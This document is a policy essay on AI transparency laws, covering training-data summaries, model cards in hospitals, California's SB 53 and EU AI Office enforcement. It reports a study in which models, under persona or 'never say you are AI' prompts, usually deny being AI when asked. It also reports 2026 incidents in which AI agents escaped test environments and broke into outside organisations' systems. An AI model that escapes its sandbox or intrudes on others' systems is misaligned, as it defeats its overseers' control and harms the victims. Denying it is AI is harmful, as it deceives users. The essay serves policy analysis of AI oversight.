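A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book would learn nothing about it from the summaries that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published under AB 2013. OpenAI's mentions publicly available data, data from partners, material from users and human trainers, and synthetic data generated by AI. Google concedes in its summary that its datasets "may include or reference material that is subject to copyright". Anthropic's is the most detailed of the three and includes some information on how the company acquires and processes data.

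Someone who wants to know whether a particular text was in a model's training data needs a membership query, a tool that checks for it. Shen and colleagues found no current policy that requires developers to offer one. They also identified the minimum information needed for each goal of data transparency, and a few of their cases show that current policies serve some of these goals better than others.

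| What someone wants to know | What they would need | What AB 2013 provides |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a product's training data include personal information | A statement from the developer | That statement |
| Whether a particular book was in the training data | A membership query | A general statement about copyrighted material |
| Whether the data represent the people a system will judge | A large random sample or the full dataset | A general description of sources |
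| Whether the people who labelled the data received fair pay | Details of who did the work and on what terms | Nothing specific |

The novelist can't establish by questioning a model whether it was trained on her work. A model can memorise a text without reproducing it on request, and it can complete a passage word for word when that passage was not in its training data, so neither a failure to reproduce her text nor an exact match proves much. A membership query, which would check whether her text is in the training data, would need a rule for what counts as the same text, since a search for exact strings misses paraphrases and translations. The query would also be expensive to run and might expose how the developer builds its models, and she would still have to trust the answer unless someone could inspect the data.

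Authors have sometimes obtained more information by suing. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a US court let the plaintiffs inspect OpenAI's training data. But only someone who already has enough evidence and money to start a lawsuit can do this. And if courts decide that training on copyrighted books is fair use, which US copyright law permits without the owner's consent, a novelist would have no claim even after learning that a model was trained on their book.

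### Who checks the disclosures

AB 2013 does not name an agency to enforce it. The likely route is California's Unfair Competition Law, under which the state's attorney general can seek up to $2,500 per violation. Breaches of the EU duties can bring fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the maximum for a company with a turnover of €10 billion is €300 million. If a euro is worth a dollar, California would have to prove 120,000 violations to reach the same sum. A court might count every affected customer as a separate violation, which would narrow the gap, or it might count a missing web page as a single violation.

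Private lawsuits are unlikely to make up for this. Someone who sues under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money because the developer failed to disclose, which is harder than showing a loss from the use of the data itself. The court can order the developer to comply or to return money, but it can't award the penalty to the person who sued.

A developer also has a good reason to stay vague. A precise admission about copyrighted data could help an author sue, and copyright claims can far exceed a $2,500 penalty for saying too little. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) notes that Anthropic settled a single copyright case for $1.5 billion.

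Advocates of AI disclosure often cite the nutrition label as a model, but American regulators have enforced food-label rules weakly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found in random samples in 1994 that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, later stopped random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels. Consumers cannot sue under federal law, although competitors can. In 2014 the US Supreme Court allowed the juice maker POM Wonderful to sue Coca-Cola over a drink sold as pomegranate juice, but a jury found for Coca-Cola in 2016.

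Nutrition labels seem to have had some effect even though enforcement was poor. Mathios found that sales of the fattiest salad dressings fell after labels became compulsory. But any laboratory can check a dressing's label by testing the product, whereas Shen and colleagues conclude that outsiders who can only query a model cannot verify the general statistics that AB 2013 requires. Weak enforcement is therefore probably a bigger problem for AI than for food.

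The EU's template at least lets readers compare developers. California prescribes no format and no central website, and unstandardised privacy disclosures have worked poorly there before.

### Whether developers change

Even if a developer published a complete and accurate account of its data, ordinary users would face the same overload as borrowers at a mortgage closing, and the document would add to the accumulation problem. Shen and colleagues therefore want disclosure rules to serve intermediaries instead.

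Disclosure also cannot put much competitive pressure on sellers unless buyers have an alternative. A shopper who disliked the fat content listed on one bottle of salad dressing could choose another from the same shelf. Most developers of large generative models start by training on as much of the internet as they can, so a customer who objects to copyrighted training data may find that every good writing tool uses it.

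The third obstacle is box-ticking, where a discloser satisfies the rule without improving anything. After American law made sesame a declared allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because a maker is less likely to be penalized for declaring too much than too little. People with the allergy then had fewer foods they could confidently buy. Google's statement that its datasets "may include" copyrighted material similarly protects Google. It covers almost any dataset, so it helps nobody choose and gives Google no reason to train on anything different.

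Developers respond somewhat to public comparison. In the Foundation Model Transparency Index, academic researchers score the companies behind large AI models out of 100 on how much they disclose about matters such as training data, computing power, testing and use. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues contacted 23 companies and scored 13. They asked companies to submit reports and gathered the information themselves for the six scored companies that did not. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

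The fall in scores overstates how much companies cut back on disclosure. The researchers substantially changed the indicators for 2025 and added newcomers such as xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. The 2024 edition had relied on reports from the companies, but in 2025 six companies did not submit one, including Mistral, which lost 37 points. The newcomers cannot explain the whole fall, because Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI lost an average of 15.5 points, though the new indicators may account for some of that. A few of the cuts in disclosure were clearly real. For example, AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

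The index mostly captures what companies chose to publish before AB 2013 took effect, so it tests Ben-Shahar and Schneider's claim that sellers will volunteer information that enough customers want. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses were much more open than those that sell to consumers, and they took the top three places. Business customers may ask more questions, although the index does not test that explanation. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that large companies want to avoid a very low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a public score can discourage extreme secrecy without producing much openness.

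### Telling people that they face a machine

An AI notice avoids several of these problems because it gives one short fact, requires no background knowledge, and can appear when someone needs it. The main practical question is whether it reaches people.

*Disclosure by Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models say they are AI when asked directly. Most of the team works at the UK's AI Security Institute. They put 20 versions of the question, such as "Are you a human?", to six text models under 35 system prompts, the background instructions a company or user gives a model. They ran each combination ten times, for 7,000 cases per model. Evasive answers counted as failures. Another AI model graded the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its grades against human judgements.

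When the system prompt described only a helpful assistant, most of the models disclosed that they were AI almost every time. When it included a human persona, such as a 20-year-old woman called Jane, the rate fell below 50% for most models. When it included an instruction never to say that the model was AI, every text model disclosed it less than 1.5% of the time. When the prompt combined an instruction always to disclose when asked with a contrary instruction, the rate was still below 25%.

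The models in the test, which included OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3, are now old, and newer ones may behave differently. The test also used single questions in English. It did not measure compliance with any law, since a company can meet its duty with a notice on the screen. But an on-screen notice doesn't work for a phone call, and a fraudster will leave it out. A model that answered truthfully regardless of its instructions would help in both cases, if the person thought to ask.

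People may also believe a label without responding any differently to the message. Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed about 1,600 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some readers that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Nearly all the readers who saw a label believed it. The messages changed people's views of the policies, but the labels did not significantly affect how much those views changed, how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it.

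So a label may fail to make readers more sceptical even when they notice and understand it. This weakens the case for disclosure more than the privacy-notice experiments do, because people in those experiments may not have taken in the text. But helping people resist persuasion is only one reason to label AI. Someone deciding whether to confide in a stranger online, or send them money, may act very differently on learning that the stranger is a machine, and the experiment did not test those choices.

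### Model cards in hospitals

The United States has tried a mandatory model card and decided to abolish it. Hospitals use predictive tools inside their electronic record systems, for instance to warn that a patient may be developing sepsis. From January 2025, developers of software with such tools had to make 31 facts about each tool available to users in plain language to keep the software's federal certification. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including the tool's output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, its funding source, and descriptions of its training and test data.

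In December 2025, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the federal office that runs the certification programme, proposed removing the requirement. In the proposal, known as HTI-5, ONC made an argument similar to Ben-Shahar and Schneider's. It wrote that most clinicians lack the time or training to use the cards, and that there was "no publicly available evidence indicating a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one. It added that the expected savings had not appeared, that other healthcare technology companies faced no such duty and that removing the burden would encourage innovation.

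Opponents replied that ONC had misjudged who the cards were for. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* argues that they were mainly for the procurement officers, compliance staff and quality committees who choose tools for a whole hospital and check them afterwards. These people compare products regularly, have some expertise and can refuse to buy, so we can infer little about how they would use the cards from the evidence on borrowers and patients.

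The California Department of Justice (2026) supported the cards, citing findings from its inquiry into hospital algorithms. Hospitals reported that they relied on vendors' assurances that tools were unbiased, and that vendors often treated the important details as proprietary. The inquiry began in August 2022, more than two years before the card requirement took effect, so at least some hospitals were probably describing the market before vendors had to provide cards. If so, vendors were not volunteering information that hospitals wanted.

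The department also cited a widely used algorithm that chose patients for extra care by predicting their healthcare costs. Black patients tended to have lower costs because they had less access to care, so the tool underestimated their needs. A card stating that the tool predicted cost could have alerted a careful committee, although nobody can say how many would have seen the problem.

Neither side measured whether hospitals with the cards chose or monitored tools better than hospitals without them, which mattered most. ONC lacked evidence after less than a year of experience, and a committee that reads a card before buying a tool leaves no public record of doing so. The department's best evidence of demand was a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents in the field rated transparency as important. The survey did not show whether they used the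 cards.

ONC released the final rule on October 26, 2026. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that the rule is much narrower than the proposal, removing 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34. But the final rule still ends the model card requirement on December 28, 2026. According to *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), a large majority of the public comments opposed dropping the cards, and ONC went ahead while acknowledging the value of transparency. The government's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers the whole rule, so it does not show what the cards cost.

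The rule also ends a requirement that had little to do with disclosure. Developers no longer have to show, as a condition of certification, that they manage their tools' risks and watch for declining performance (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*). Clinicians' failure to read model cards is not a reason for this change, because risk management can protect patients even if nobody reads about it.

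ONC pointed to the FDA and a federal nondiscrimination rule as the proper safeguards, but many of the tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. Hospitals can still require the 31 items in their purchase contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends. A large hospital group may well get them, but a small hospital with one health-record supplier and no AI committee has much less power to insist on them.

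## Safety disclosures read by regulators and experts

Unlike a borrower at a mortgage closing, a regulator reads an AI developer's safety report as part of the job and has colleagues who can explain the technical parts. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's evidence about ordinary readers therefore has little bearing on laws that require frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable AI models) to disclose how they handle safety. Their account of how a disclosure can fail is still useful, because only part of that account depends on the reader.

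### What professional readers change

Literacy, attention and decision aversion are mostly not obstacles for professional readers. In the invented calculation from the first section, six steps with a 70% chance of success each gave an overall chance of about 12%. If professional readers are certain to read and understand the document, four uncertain steps remain and the chance rises to 0.7⁴, or about 24%. Most disclosures would still fail, because the mandate may be vague, the developer may prefer to reveal little, nobody may be able to check the developer's claims, or the reader may have no power to act.

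Research on financial disclosure suggests that the last two problems matter a good deal. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, cites a study by Christensen, Hail and Leuz, which found that the benefits of new accounting disclosures were concentrated in places that strengthened enforcement at the same time. It also cites Honigsberg, who found that disclosure rules for hedge funds brought benefits even without enforcement by regulators. Those funds had sophisticated investors, who can usually take their money elsewhere. A researcher has no comparable threat to make after finding a worrying passage in a system card, the long document that accompanies a leading AI system and usually reports its safety tests.

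Guha and colleagues conclude that a disclosure works best when its readers can understand it, act on it and verify it. Experts can understand it, but the law has to provide much of their power to act on it and verify it.

### What the state laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect at the start of 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish some documents and send others only to the state's Office of Emergency Services.

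| What the developer must produce | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| A safety framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks | The public | Updated every year |
| A transparency report on a model's capabilities, intended uses, limits and risk assessments | The public | Before releasing a new or substantially modified model |
| A summary of the catastrophic risks from its own internal use of its models | The state | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |
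| A report of any critical safety incident | The state | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |

The framework must also describe how the developer protects unreleased models from theft, according to Brookings. *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* explains that the public cannot obtain the incident reports through records requests. The state office will give the governor and legislature an anonymised summary each year. Outside experts can read a developer's promises without seeing its incident reports. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that the law also protects employees who report catastrophic risks and lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation.

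The law requires developers to follow the frameworks they write for themselves. The first prominent test of this arrangement came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) describes its analysis. In May 2026 OpenAI published a framework that committed it to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four categories, including loss of control. The Midas Project found no such tiers in the system cards for three later releases, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with the law. It had assessed the models under a different internal policy, which, according to the Midas Project, does not cover loss of control.

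Only the attorney general and the courts can decide whether OpenAI broke the law. But the episode counts against Ben-Shahar and Schneider's view that intermediaries do not need mandates, because the watchdog based its accusation on a document that SB 53 required OpenAI to publish. The episode also shows a weakness in the law's design, since a developer that gets into trouble over a precise promise can make a vaguer one the following year.

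The watchdog could see that the tiers were missing, but it could not have checked them even if OpenAI had published them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

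Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, goes further by requiring frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year. It also sets rules for the auditors' access and for publishing the results (Transparency Coalition, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*). New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, shares the core of California's law, including published safety frameworks and incident reports, but does not require annual audits. Illinois passed its law only in 2026, so California's is the only one of the three with much of a record to examine.

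California has prepared for AI audits but does not yet require them. Under two recent laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, the state will develop standards for auditors and keep a register of them, and only registered auditors may offer AI audits. The Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for such rules, compares AI auditors to accounting firms, whose reputations depend on honest work. It cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. The example supports the point about reputation, but Enron's investors had relied on those audits and still lost their money.

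### Evidence for later laws, or too little too late

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later laws. Ben-Shahar and Schneider's findings have little bearing on that defense. Lawmakers who regulate AI early may lock in rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by having developers, who have much of the expertise, choose their own safety practices and disclose their reasons. Government bodies check the claims, and lawmakers can draw on the results when they write later laws.

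On this view, a safety report can succeed even if no customer reads it. But this defence depends heavily on verification, and Singer and colleagues accept that California still has to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Three people who worked on the report now work at organisations closely involved: one at the state office that receives the incident reports, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.

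The Stanford Law School commentary *California's Disclosure Gambit* rejects this approach as too weak for a technology that the law itself treats as potentially catastrophic. It points out that developers must describe their precautions but need not prove them effective. The statute does not define an adequate risk assessment, and a developer may release a model that fails the developer's own safety tests. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have prohibited the release of models that failed defined tests, but the governor vetoed it.

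The commentary also argues that financial disclosure did not prevent the crash of 2008 and that nutrition labels have not ended obesity. These examples show that disclosure was not enough, but not whether things would have been worse without it. The stronger objection is that evidence collected for a future law does no good if the catastrophe comes before the law, and nobody knows how much time there is.

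Ben-Shahar and Schneider's warning that a disclosure law lets legislators drop harder reforms also seems relevant. California enacted SB 53 after SB 1047 failed, though the alternative to SB 53 may have been no law at all.

Stronger tools have their own problems. In 2023, before any of these state laws, Guha and colleagues set out those problems by asking whether the technology exists to comply with each tool and whether a government could run it.

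| Tool | What it involves | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer gives information to the public | Developers cannot produce some of the information, and agencies may be unable to check the rest |
| Registration | The developer gives information to the government | The criteria may not track risk, and developers may evade them |
| Licensing | The government decides who may build or operate a model | One standard rarely suits every use, and licences may protect established companies |
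| Auditing | An auditor examines the system | Experts lack agreed measures, independence is hard to maintain, and audits are expensive |

All four tools need skilled officials, and fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs in the United States entered public service in 2022. Although developers write the reports, a government that wants them to be accurate has to pay for inspectors, so disclosure costs more than it appears to. American agencies have struggled even to describe their own AI. A 2020 order required them to publish inventories of it, but at most half of the agencies known to use AI did so. The border agency left out its facial recognition system, which it refused to classify as AI.

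Guha and colleagues were more hopeful about adverse event reporting, in which developers report harms as they occur, much as the FDA collects reports on drugs. These reports cover events that have already happened, so developers do not have to predict what their models might do.

### The incidents of 2026

In late July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had left their test environment, reached the internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during tests.

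Little in American law requires such an announcement. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, an explainer for Reuters, found no general federal duty to disclose dangerous AI behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. Companies must report some incidents for other reasons:

- A public company has four business days to disclose a cybersecurity incident once it judges the incident material to investors.
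- All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data.
- Federal laws add similar duties in industries such as healthcare and finance.

A developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to tell anyone if none of these conditions applies.

California said that the Hugging Face incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law counts a developer's loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Lawmakers wrote the reporting duty for catastrophes, so it missed the kind of early warning that the "trust but verify" approach needs most.

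OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposal would cover only conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The disclosures had more effect in Europe, where they reached readers with legal powers. OpenAI and Anthropic informed EU officials of the incidents. On August 2, the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose models, gained the power to enforce the AI Act. It can demand information and seek fines for incomplete or misleading answers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that if the answers are not enough, the office can evaluate a model itself, appoint independent experts and require access to the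 source code. A company that breaks the rules also risks the fines described in the previous section.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 AI companies received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

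On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing their replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Four months after the disclosures, it had asked detailed questions but announced no findings.

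The AI Office's staff understood what was missing and could demand it, which is more than a borrower can do with a vague form. Two obstacles may still prevent the staff from getting the missing information.

The AI Act exempts research, testing and development, and both incidents happened during tests. Barry Scannell, a lawyer at William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". An unnamed Commission official replied that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports both remarks. If Scannell is right, the Commission has strong powers over released models but may be unable to use them on the incidents that prompted its questions.

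The AI Office is also small for the task. The Next Web reported in 2026 that its unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 people, and that the office and its outside evaluators had struggled to get access to some models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The office is adding 38 people, according to Fortune (2026). Regulators may therefore face their own accumulation problem, since a few dozen specialists must now read a growing number of safety reports and answers from more than 30 companies.

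### Whether the consequences discourage candour

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed incidents that California did not require them to report. The Commission's questions followed, the US Federal Trade Commission demanded documents about safety incidents from both companies, and a legal nonprofit sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. OpenAI called the suit completely without merit. Another developer might conclude that it is safer not to disclose incidents voluntarily.

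A simple calculation shows when that would be true. Suppose an investigation costs a company C whether it confesses or gets caught, that concealment carries an extra penalty F, and that the chance of getting caught is p. Confession costs C, while silence costs p(C + F) on average. Confession is therefore cheaper only if

F > C(1 − p)/p.

If the chance of getting caught is 25%, the penalty for concealment has to be more than three times what the investigation would cost the company. California's maximum of $1 million per violation is then enough only if the investigation would cost less than about $333,000. For the July incidents, the penalty under SB 53 was zero because the law did not require a report.

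The calculation leaves out the damage to a company's reputation if a cover-up is discovered, which may be much larger than any fine. The chance of getting caught was probably also well above 25% in July, because an organisation may notice that an AI agent has entered its systems and go public first. A developer has more reason to stay silent when a model does something alarming inside the developer's own network and nobody outside could know.

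Later events do not show whether scrutiny discourages disclosure. OpenAI disclosed six more incidents in September, after the first EU requests had gone out (CBS News, *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*). The scrutiny did not stop OpenAI from disclosing incidents, though the company might have disclosed more, or less, without the pressure. In October, independent experts who advise the Commission raised concerns that many incidents may go unreported. There are few early cases and no comparison group, and nobody outside the companies can count the incidents that developers did not disclose.

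Lawmakers can make candour less risky for developers without giving up investigations. SB 53 already keeps incident reports confidential, and the AI Office has opened a channel for whistleblowers, which raises the chance that concealment will be discovered. A duty to report escapes from test environments, whether or not anyone is hurt, would leave developers less choice about what to disclose. If regulators can find the developers that fail to report, it would also mean that those that do report are no longer the only ones to face questions.
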